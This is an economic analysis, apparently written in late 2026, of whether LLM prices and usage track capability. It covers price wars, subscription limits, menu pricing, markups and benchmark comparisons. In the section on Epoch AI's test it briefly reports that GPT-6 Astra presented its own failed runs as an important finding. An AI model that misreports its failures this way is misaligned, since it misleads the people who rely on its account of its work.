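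Some trials are free. Google offered an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash at no charge in December 2024, with limited capacity, and launched the paid version in February 2025. A price of zero contains no information about capability. A free trial can also raise usage after it ends if firms keep using the model out of habit once they have to pay, and the market-share method would count that extra usage as quality.

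### Prices that stay fixed

Demirer and colleagues found that about 1.8% of closed-model listings and 5.5% of open-weight listings change price each week. These rates imply that prices change about every 56 weeks on average for a closed model and every 18 weeks for an open-weight one. Weighted by usage, the average gap is about 111 weeks for closed models and 10 weeks for open-weight ones.

Few models stay popular for that long. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed in February of that year. So a typical closed model probably keeps its launch price for as long as many people use it.

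Developers also tend to keep the price of each tier the same from one model to the next. VentureBeat's *AI price wars* reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 at the same price as Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that the new model beat Claude Fable 5 on several benchmarks at half the price per token. It also scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems. That was nearly four times the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same input price and a higher output price. This is only one test, but it shows that two models at about the same price can perform very differently.

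DeepSeek, a developer of open-weight models, charged the same prices for two models even further apart in time. It charged $0.14 and $0.28 for V2 in 2024, according to *Prices Tumble*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. It charged the same for V4 Flash in April 2026, so comparing the two models by price would miss two years of progress.

### The price war of 2026

In June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was considering price cuts to win back business customers from Anthropic. According to a summary of the story, *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude* (Bonggolto, 2026), OpenAI wanted to move before Anthropic made a similar cut. Seven weeks later, OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra and attributed the cuts to efficiency. The report suggests that competition was already a motive in June, but OpenAI's explanation may also be true, since the engineering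 work may have been under way by then.

Woolf lists the announcements from June to September and sees a clear tit-for-tat. The order of events is weak evidence for this, because the two companies made announcements so often that almost any price cut would have followed one from the other company. On 22 September they released cheaper models within hours of each other, which left little time to react, though each may have anticipated the other.

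Identical prices are better evidence of strategic pricing. Luna originally had the same $1 input price as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-6 Astra launched two days after Claude Fable 5.1 at the same $10 and $50, and by November their successors both cost $8 and $40. OpenAI also lowered the cache-read price of GPT-6.1 Sol to 5% of its input price, the ratio Anthropic already used for Opus 5.5. The two companies run different models on different mixes of chips, so their costs are unlikely to match this closely, and at least one company was probably copying the other's prices.

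A matched price could still contain some information, because a seller chooses which rival to match. Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in late October. But OpenAI could see the same benchmark scores as everyone else, so its choice isn't an independent check on them.

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* notes that Google also cut prices within weeks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes customers with rising bills switching to models from Moonshot and DeepSeek.

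OpenAI and Anthropic both said in September that they were passing on efficiency savings. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, told Nolan that the two were in a price war that reduced their ability to profit. Both accounts can be true, because lower costs make price cuts affordable and competition determines how much of the savings customers get. GPU rents were rising at the time, so cheaper hardware is unlikely to explain both companies' cuts, but several companies could have found similar software improvements at once.

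An earlier price war shows that companies can cut prices by more than their costs fall. After DeepSeek cut the price of V2 in 2024, Alibaba and ByteDance reduced theirs to between $0.06 and $0.11 per million tokens, and Baidu made two models free, according to *Prices Tumble*. Efficiency gains alone cannot explain Baidu's cuts, because running a model always costs something.

### Did OpenAI cut Luna's price because of DeepSeek?

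The token prices fit Woolf's view that Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro cost $0.435 per million input tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. Luna's input price fell from more than twice that to less than half. OpenAI also made its deepest cut on its cheapest model, where open-weight rivals were strongest, and didn't cut the price of its most expensive one.

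The timing is harder to explain. DeepSeek V4 Flash had cost $0.14 since April, so OpenAI presumably knew about it when it announced Luna at $1. In July, OpenAI learned how Luna was selling. Luna and Terra together had only 0.7% of OpenRouter's tokens before the discounts. Customers may have stayed away because DeepSeek was cheaper. In that case, Woolf is right about the cause and OpenAI misjudged the launch price. Google's new low-cost models, released on 21 July, may also have contributed.

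The efficiency gains that OpenAI published explain only part of the price cut. Limited capacity makes the rest harder to explain. The day before the cut, OpenAI wrote that demand was growing faster than capacity, and a company short of computing has little reason to encourage far more use of a model. A cheaper Luna could still save computing if users moved work to it from larger models. OpenAI suggested dividing work this way, with Sol planning a programming job and Luna carrying it out. But Sol's usage on OpenRouter rose slightly during the promotion, so the data there show no such shift.

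Whatever the motive, the cut changed the relationship between price and capability. Tom's Hardware notes that Luna at its highest setting scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship in March. GPT-5.4 cost 2.5 times as much per token as Luna on 29 July and 12.5 times as much on 30 July.

### Subscriptions and rate limits

Many heavy users pay a flat monthly fee for a usage allowance, so their price per token depends on how much of the allowance they use.

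*Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026), a physics paper, includes an unusually careful record of AI use under a subscription. The researchers used AI agents for about two months and calculated that the tokens would have cost about as much at list prices as their conventional computing, which they put at $6,000 to $20,000. If they had a plan like Anthropic's most expensive one, at $200 a month, they paid $400, or between a fifteenth and a fiftieth of the list price.

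The seller could lose money on such a customer. If serving cost 15% of the list price, in line with Anthropic's 85% gross margin, the physicists' tokens cost $900 to $3,000 to produce. On the same assumption, a $200 plan breaks even at about $1,300 of list-price usage a month and a $20 plan at about $130. Light users who pay the same fee make up for the heavy ones, so a loss on one customer doesn't mean the plan loses money.

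Outsiders can't see how many tokens subscribers use or what they pay per token. If the physicists used a model developer's own application, their tokens would not appear in OpenRouter's data. If the programmers who use models most intensively prefer subscriptions, API data also underrepresent the people with the most demanding work.

A seller can change how much usage a subscription includes without changing its fee. When OpenAI cut the API prices of Luna and Terra, it kept subscription prices and quotas the same but made each use of those models count for less against the quota. If the credits charged per use fell in proportion to the API price, a subscriber who used only Luna could use it five times as much for the same fee.

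Anthropic used limits in a similar way when it introduced the token-counting method that can count up to 35% more tokens in the same text. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool Claude Code, said it had raised rate limits "to make up for it", according to Tunguz. A subscriber whose limit rose by 35% would have lost nothing, but API customers did not get this offset.

A seller without enough computing can restrict how much each customer uses instead of raising its price. Its list price then stays below what some customers would pay, so an outsider judging by that price would underestimate how much they value the model. Token counts also understate demand in this case, because they measure how much the seller could supply.

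### Why sellers offer several plans

Menu pricing, or offering plans at different prices, lets a seller charge customers differently without knowing who they are. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, work out the most profitable menu for a single seller that knows how many customers of each kind exist but can't identify them. If the plan for light users were cheap and generous, heavy users would choose it too, so it has to be unattractive to them.

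Their framework reduces each customer to one number, θ (theta), which measures the customer's overall demand for tokens across all their tasks. This works if the value of tokens follows a particular formula in which each extra token on a task is worth less than the one before. Each customer then pays an upfront fee and a price per token:

price per token = cost × θ / φ(θ)

φ(θ) = θ − (1 − *F*(θ)) / *f*(θ)

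Here *F*(θ) is the share of customers with a lower θ, and *f*(θ) measures how common customers with that θ are. For the heaviest user, *F* is 1, so φ equals θ and the price per token equals cost. Lighter users pay a higher markup.

In the worked example, θ runs from 0 to 1, serving a token costs 0.125, and the seller makes no offer to customers whose θ is below one third. The table applies the formulas to three customers who use the same model. The units are arbitrary.

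| θ | Tokens bought | Price per token | Upfront fee | Average paid per token, fee included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The lightest user pays about three times as much per token as the heaviest of the three. (The paper's abstract refers to higher markups for more intensive users, but the formula gives them lower markups on each token. What rises with use is the upfront fee.)

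A later version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), describes a contract in which customers buy a budget and spend it on tokens priced at cost. The seller's profit comes from what it charges for the budget. The price per token would therefore not reveal the markup, and so would not reveal what customers think the model is worth.

Real plans resemble these menus. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), the Toulouse School of Economics' explainer on the research, gives the example of Anthropic's plans, which cost from $20 to $200 a month and offer different amounts of use of the same family of models. OpenAI's plans also differ in their models, since the company reserved its most advanced reasoning for the $200 tier.

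TSE instead argues that charging every API customer the same rate per token is a sign that developers put growth ahead of short-term profit. This argument is weak because, in the theory, a seller that wanted to maximize total value would charge only the cost of each token, but Anthropic's margin shows that it charges far more. Anthropic also negotiates discounts with large customers, so the uniform rate applies only to customers without a deal.

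### High and low prices as signals of quality

Economists have a theory of how a price could reveal quality without any test. *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1984; journal publication 1986) studies a new product whose quality buyers discover only by using it. The seller knows the quality and chooses an introductory price and an advertising budget. A price is a credible signal if a seller with a bad product would lose money by charging the same price.

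Suppose it costs $2 to serve a customer during a free trial. Customers who try a good model stay and bring in $5 of later profit, while those who try a bad one mostly leave and bring in $1. The trial earns the seller of the good model $3 per customer and loses the seller of the bad one $1. Only the seller of the good model would offer the trial, so customers can take the low price as a sign of quality.

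A high price can also signal quality. Suppose a good model costs $3 per customer to serve and a bad one costs $0.50. If both sellers charge $4, the good model's seller loses $1 of profit for each customer the price drives away, while the bad model's seller loses $3.50. The bad model's seller may therefore prefer a lower price.

So under this theory, higher quality can lead to either a low price or a high one. An outsider would need to know the sellers' costs and how many customers return before deciding which to expect.

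Token sales also fit the conditions poorly. A programmer can try a model on a real task for a few dollars, so the price adds little to what buyers can learn directly. A developer with a mediocre model and patient investors can afford to lose money on a free trial. Milgrom and Roberts's result is for a single seller, and when rivals match each other's prices, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, buyers can't use price to tell them apart.

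*Brands' quality levels, prices, and advertising outlays* (1996) compared the prices of nearly 200 ordinary products with quality ratings from *Consumer Reports*, an American product-testing magazine. Price was less closely related to quality for innovative goods, and more closely related where quality could vary a lot. Language models are innovative and vary a great deal in quality, so the study leaves unclear how closely their prices should follow quality.

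### What counts as a subsidy

Commentators often call token prices subsidized, but they use the word for two different situations. A seller may charge less than the serving cost and lose money on every extra token. Or it may charge more than the serving cost but too little to recover what it spent on training, research and staff.

Here, a price counts as a discount only if it is below serving cost. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train and costs $1 per million tokens to serve, and its most profitable price is $3 per million. If the developer sells 300 trillion tokens at that price, it earns $600 million above serving cost and never recovers the training cost, but no other price would have earned more. The $3 price reflects serving cost and demand as usual, and doesn't depend on the training cost.

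Anthropic's 85% margin means it isn't selling below serving cost overall. The margin is an average, so Anthropic may still lose money on some products or customers, most likely heavy subscribers. OpenAI may also be selling Luna below serving cost, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The evidence is less clear-cut on whether prices cover full costs. A company can make a large profit on each token and still lose money overall. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 covered its computing for both serving and training, but salaries, sales and other expenses had to come out of the remaining 42% of revenue.

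Tunguz argued in May 2026 that OpenAI had seemingly subsidized its flagship models and then raised prices. In this view, developers cut prices when they have plenty of cash and raise them when cash is tight. The argument relies only on list prices, which would show the same fall and rise if the later models were more expensive to run. OpenAI also began cutting prices again ten weeks later, which in this view would mean its finances had suddenly improved.

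### Elasticities and markups

The textbook markup rule is another way to estimate how far prices are above cost. It implies a gross margin of 1 / *e*, where *e* is the size of the price elasticity. The table shows the margins implied by the elasticity estimates from earlier sections and, for comparison, the elasticity implied by Anthropic's margin.

| Elasticity | Source | Price as a multiple of serving cost | Gross margin |
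|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | Hosts of the same open-weight model | 10.1 | 90% |
| 1.18 | Implied by Anthropic's margin | 6.7 | 85% |
| 1.9 | The GPT-5.6 Terra discount | 2.1 | 53% |

The multiple of ten was already hard to believe of hosts that undercut one another, and their actual prices don't support it. In 2024, *Prices Tumble* reports, hosts charged an average of $0.78 per million input tokens and $0.95 per million output tokens for Llama 3 70B. The rough cost calculation in the previous section, for a model of the same size, gave $0.11 and $0.99. With three parts input to one part output, the price was about 2.5 times cost, or 1.2 times if the machines stood idle half the time. (The calculation uses chip rents from 2026, so it is only a rough guide to 2024.)

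An elasticity of 1.11 would also mean that hosts were giving up profit. A host that charged 1.5 times its cost could raise its price by 10%, lose about 10% of its usage and earn 17% more profit. Every host would keep raising its price until the price reached ten times cost. Since hosts don't do this, usage must eventually respond much more than it does from one day to the next.

The figure implied by Anthropic's margin is more believable, because customers have fewer substitutes for Claude than for one host among many. It still doesn't measure demand, because Anthropic sells several models and wants to grow, and the accounts don't show how far either fact moves its prices from the rule.

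## Prices and usage compared with independent measures of capability

Copied prices, outdated prices and high markups all make price a doubtful guide to capability. By November 2026, several groups had tested the newest models on work that developers couldn't easily train for, so outsiders could check how closely price tracked capability.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of its Intelligence Index since it rebuilt the index on 27 October, so leaked questions should distort it less than before. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of them.

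The table covers ten models. The Index scores and costs come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* and the firm's other pages, and the Remote Labor Index scores come from Anthropic. Index scores are for each model's best effort setting. Cost per task is the average cost of one Index task, including cached input and reasoning tokens.

| Model | List price, input / output | Cost per task | Intelligence Index | Remote Labor Index |
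|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $26.54 | 65 | 41.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $4.00 | 62 | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $2 / $10 | $7.76 | 60 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $10.04 | 59 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1.01 | 57 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $6.24 | 57 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | – | 55 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | – | 50 | 17.9% |
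| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.41 | 36 | – |
| Muse Ember | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.14 | 36 | – |

(Willison's October figures were 53 for both GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. They probably reflect other effort settings or a slightly different version of the Index.)

All ten models charge five times as much for output as for input, so their price ranking is the same however a blended price weights the two. The rank correlation between list price and Index score is 0.46, but with only ten models, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.85. Nearly all of the correlation comes from Haiku and Ember, which are very cheap and score far below the rest. Without them it is −0.07, so the result depends largely on which models are included. Using Gemini 4 Carbon's December price of $4 for input and $20 for output also raises the correlation to 0.51, although no model in the table changed.

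The score depends on the effort setting, which the list price does not reflect. GPT-6 Astra scores 43 at low effort and 57 at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis. This 14-point difference is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst of the eight larger models. The model generated 10 million output tokens on the Index at low effort and 54 million at maximum.

Cost per task follows the score more closely than list price does. Across the eight models with both figures, its rank correlation with the score is 0.81, against 0.64 for list price. But cost per task comes from the same test runs as the score, and a model that reasons for longer usually costs more and scores higher, so the two are bound to agree to some extent. Cost per task also reflects differences in efficiency. Haiku and Ember have the same list price and score, yet Haiku costs three times as much per task.

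### Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5

The strongest evidence that price tracks capability comes from a pair of current Anthropic models. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, scores six points higher on the Index and finishes 41.3% of the freelance projects, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5. If each model attempted all 240 projects, chance could move a score near 20% by about five points either way, so it would not explain a 20-point gap. Anthropic makes both models, so brand, privacy terms and customer support can't explain the difference in price.

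The size of the price gap does not indicate the size of the capability gap. Fable costs twice as much as Opus and scores about twice as high on the Remote Labor Index, but a tenth higher on the Intelligence Index. Opus scores slightly higher on one rating of knowledge work in Anthropic's table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable no better than Opus for most purposes and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic similarly suggests that customers start with Opus for everyday work.

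Tracking one model line over time gives the opposite result. Anthropic cut the price by 20% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, while the score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 17.9% to 41.3%, the largest improvement in the table. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) puts the cut in the context of a price war and Anthropic's approaching stock market listing. An outsider who took the lower price as a sign of lower capability would have been wrong.

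### GPT-6 Astra and two cheaper models

GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as Opus 5.5. It scores 57 on the Index, and Opus 5.5 scores 59. The two are effectively tied on the Remote Labor Index, with 20.8% for Astra and 21.3% for Opus 5.5. The regression results from late 2025 would have predicted that Astra would lead by about two points. Of the four models with a Remote Labor Index score, the two most expensive have the two lowest scores.

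Release dates explain much of this. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are about three weeks older than Opus 5.5, and OpenAI did not change GPT-6 Astra's list price when it released the cheaper GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Astra has a higher list price per token than Opus but costs less per task ($6.24 versus $10.04), because Opus uses more tokens. An outsider has to decide which measure to treat as the price before drawing conclusions from it.

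The sharpest mismatch between price and measured capability involves two OpenAI models. GPT-6.1 Sol costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reported that at launch it scored one point below Astra on the company's Index and cost $0.72 per task, against $3.26 for Astra. On the rebuilt Index in October, it was two points behind. GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, has since matched Astra's score.

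The tests also support Woolf's impression of the two Sol models, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored four points higher than GPT-6 Sol.

Astra's higher price could reflect its running cost or a strength that the Index doesn't measure. But OpenAI also kept the old price on a model after its cheaper line had caught up with it, and that alone would produce the same gap.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, the research group that studied falling token prices, also tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round. Staff grade each result on the points they would check in a colleague's work, and the score is the share of points the model meets. At 100%, Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

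The grading catches mistakes that an ordinary benchmark might miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in October at 65%, and both cost $10 and $50. They were three points apart on the Remote Labor Index, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable on Epoch's capability index. Only the Intelligence Index showed a clear difference, at 57 against 50. For this pair, equal prices were a better guide to performance on real work than the best-known capability score.

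The same reasoning failed in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the successors to both models along with four others. None of the six met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two nearly tie at the top of Epoch's capability index. Both cost $8 and $40, so their list prices did not reflect the gap.

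Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight days before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. During those eight days, Fable 5.2 cost 20% less than OpenAI's best model, GPT-6 Astra, but scored twice as high on the Remote Labor Index. Comparing their prices would therefore have wrongly suggested that GPT-6 Astra was more capable.

Usage could not have revealed the gap in advance either, because Hong's results came out the day GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. Token counts from the following weeks would mix lasting customers with people trying out two new models. Woolf also describes OpenRouter in October as the place to go for open-weight models, so its customers are an increasingly poor sample for comparing two expensive closed models.

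Even when two models have the same list price, inferring quality from their market shares requires adjusting for price if buyers care about the cost of a finished job. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same list price, but Fable costs 6.6 times as much per Index task. If the two models handled equal numbers of jobs despite this difference, then at equal cost per job Fable would get about 8 times as many jobs as Astra with an elasticity of 1.1, and about 36 times as many with an elasticity of 1.9.

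Token counts have a related problem, because models that write more have higher counts. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model used 275 million output tokens in one run of the Index, five times GPT-6 Astra's total. Two models with the same customers doing the same work could therefore have very different shares of all tokens.

Epoch's result is limited because the tasks come from a single research organization, whose staff grade the answers by hand. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they found it bad at software engineering, and called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also places Astra ahead on robotics and building 3D scenes, but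 behind on factual knowledge. If each model is better at different work, equal prices may reasonably reflect their average capability, but they wouldn't help a buyer who needs a model for the kind of research Epoch does.

### Restricted models and rare abilities

If a developer keeps its strongest model for its own staff, that model has no price or customer usage, so market data describe only the best model the developer sells.

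Restricted models have prices, but the prices may not reflect the abilities that set them apart. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that both models cost $8 and $40, although Anthropic gives Mythos 5.2 only to customers it has verified, such as security teams. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known software vulnerabilities, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Finding vulnerabilities is among the abilities that governments worry about most. On Fable, many questions about cybersecurity and biology go to a weaker Opus model instead.

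Because of these substitutions, Fable's scores also partly reflect another model's answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, a fallback model answered some of the questions in about 8% of the Index's tasks. Buyers pay for that mixture, so even a perfect market signal would measure the product on sale and not the underlying model.

A similar problem arises with abilities that few customers need. Suppose a model has 100 potential buyers, each willing to pay $10 for ordinary work, and five of them would pay $100 for help with theoretical physics. A seller that has to charge everyone the same price makes $1,000 at $10 and only $500 at $100. It therefore charges $10, the same price it would charge without the physics skill. Usage barely changes either, because only five buyers want that skill.

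Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. That matters a great deal for judging how close AI is to doing original science, but too few physicists would pay for it to affect the market much. A seller with two models can charge those physicists more, as Anthropic does with Fable and Opus, but only while enough customers will pay the difference. Kan and colleagues think many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2.

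### Does unexplained price predict later scores?

All of these comparisons use price and capability measured at the same time. A stronger test would be whether the part of price that benchmarks can't explain predicts how the same models score on later tests. If buyers and sellers know something that benchmarks miss, it should show up in the results of better tests.

To run it, an outsider would pick a date and regress the log of price on the capability scores available then, with controls for age, developer and whether a model is open-weight. The residual is the unexplained price. The outsider would then wait for new evaluations of those exact models and fit

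later score = *a* + *b* × earlier score + *c* × unexplained price + error

If *c* is reliably above zero, price contains information about capability that the earlier scores lacked. The same test works for demand, with inferred quality in place of unexplained price. The later evaluations should use tasks that didn't exist at the starting date, because otherwise buyers and sellers could already have seen the results.

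The October rebuild of the Index allows a small version of this test. In September, Fable 5.1 led the old Index, GPT-6 Astra was close behind, and GPT-6.1 Sol was one point below Astra. Sol cost a fifth as much as the other two, a much larger difference than their scores explained. If the unexplained part reflected capability that the old Index missed, both models should have pulled further ahead of Sol on the new tests. Astra's lead over Sol grew from one point to two, which could be due to rounding, but Fable 5.1 fell to five points below Sol.

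The price of GPT-6 Astra is weak evidence that prices reveal capability before independent tests do. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September at 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a revised Index that put Astra four points ahead, and by the end of the month the lead was six. The price was set before the lead widened, but OpenAI already had its own test results by then, and a two-point change could easily come from revisions to the tests.

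A proper version would need far more models. If unexplained price had a correlation of 0.2 with later scores, after allowing for earlier ones, it would take about 190 models to detect it 80% of the time. Zhu has more than enough price data for this, with monthly list prices going back to February 2024, but too few later scores. Only 12 models in Zhu's data have a score on the Remote Labor Index, and with 12 models the correlation would have to be about 0.75 to be detected as reliably.

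The choice of models could also bias the answer. Evaluators who grade by hand can test only a few models, and they usually pick famous or expensive ones. They may never go back and score cheap models that turned out to be surprisingly good, or expensive ones that buyers soon abandoned. The test would therefore work best if evaluators drew models at random from the price list, including ones that hardly anyone uses.
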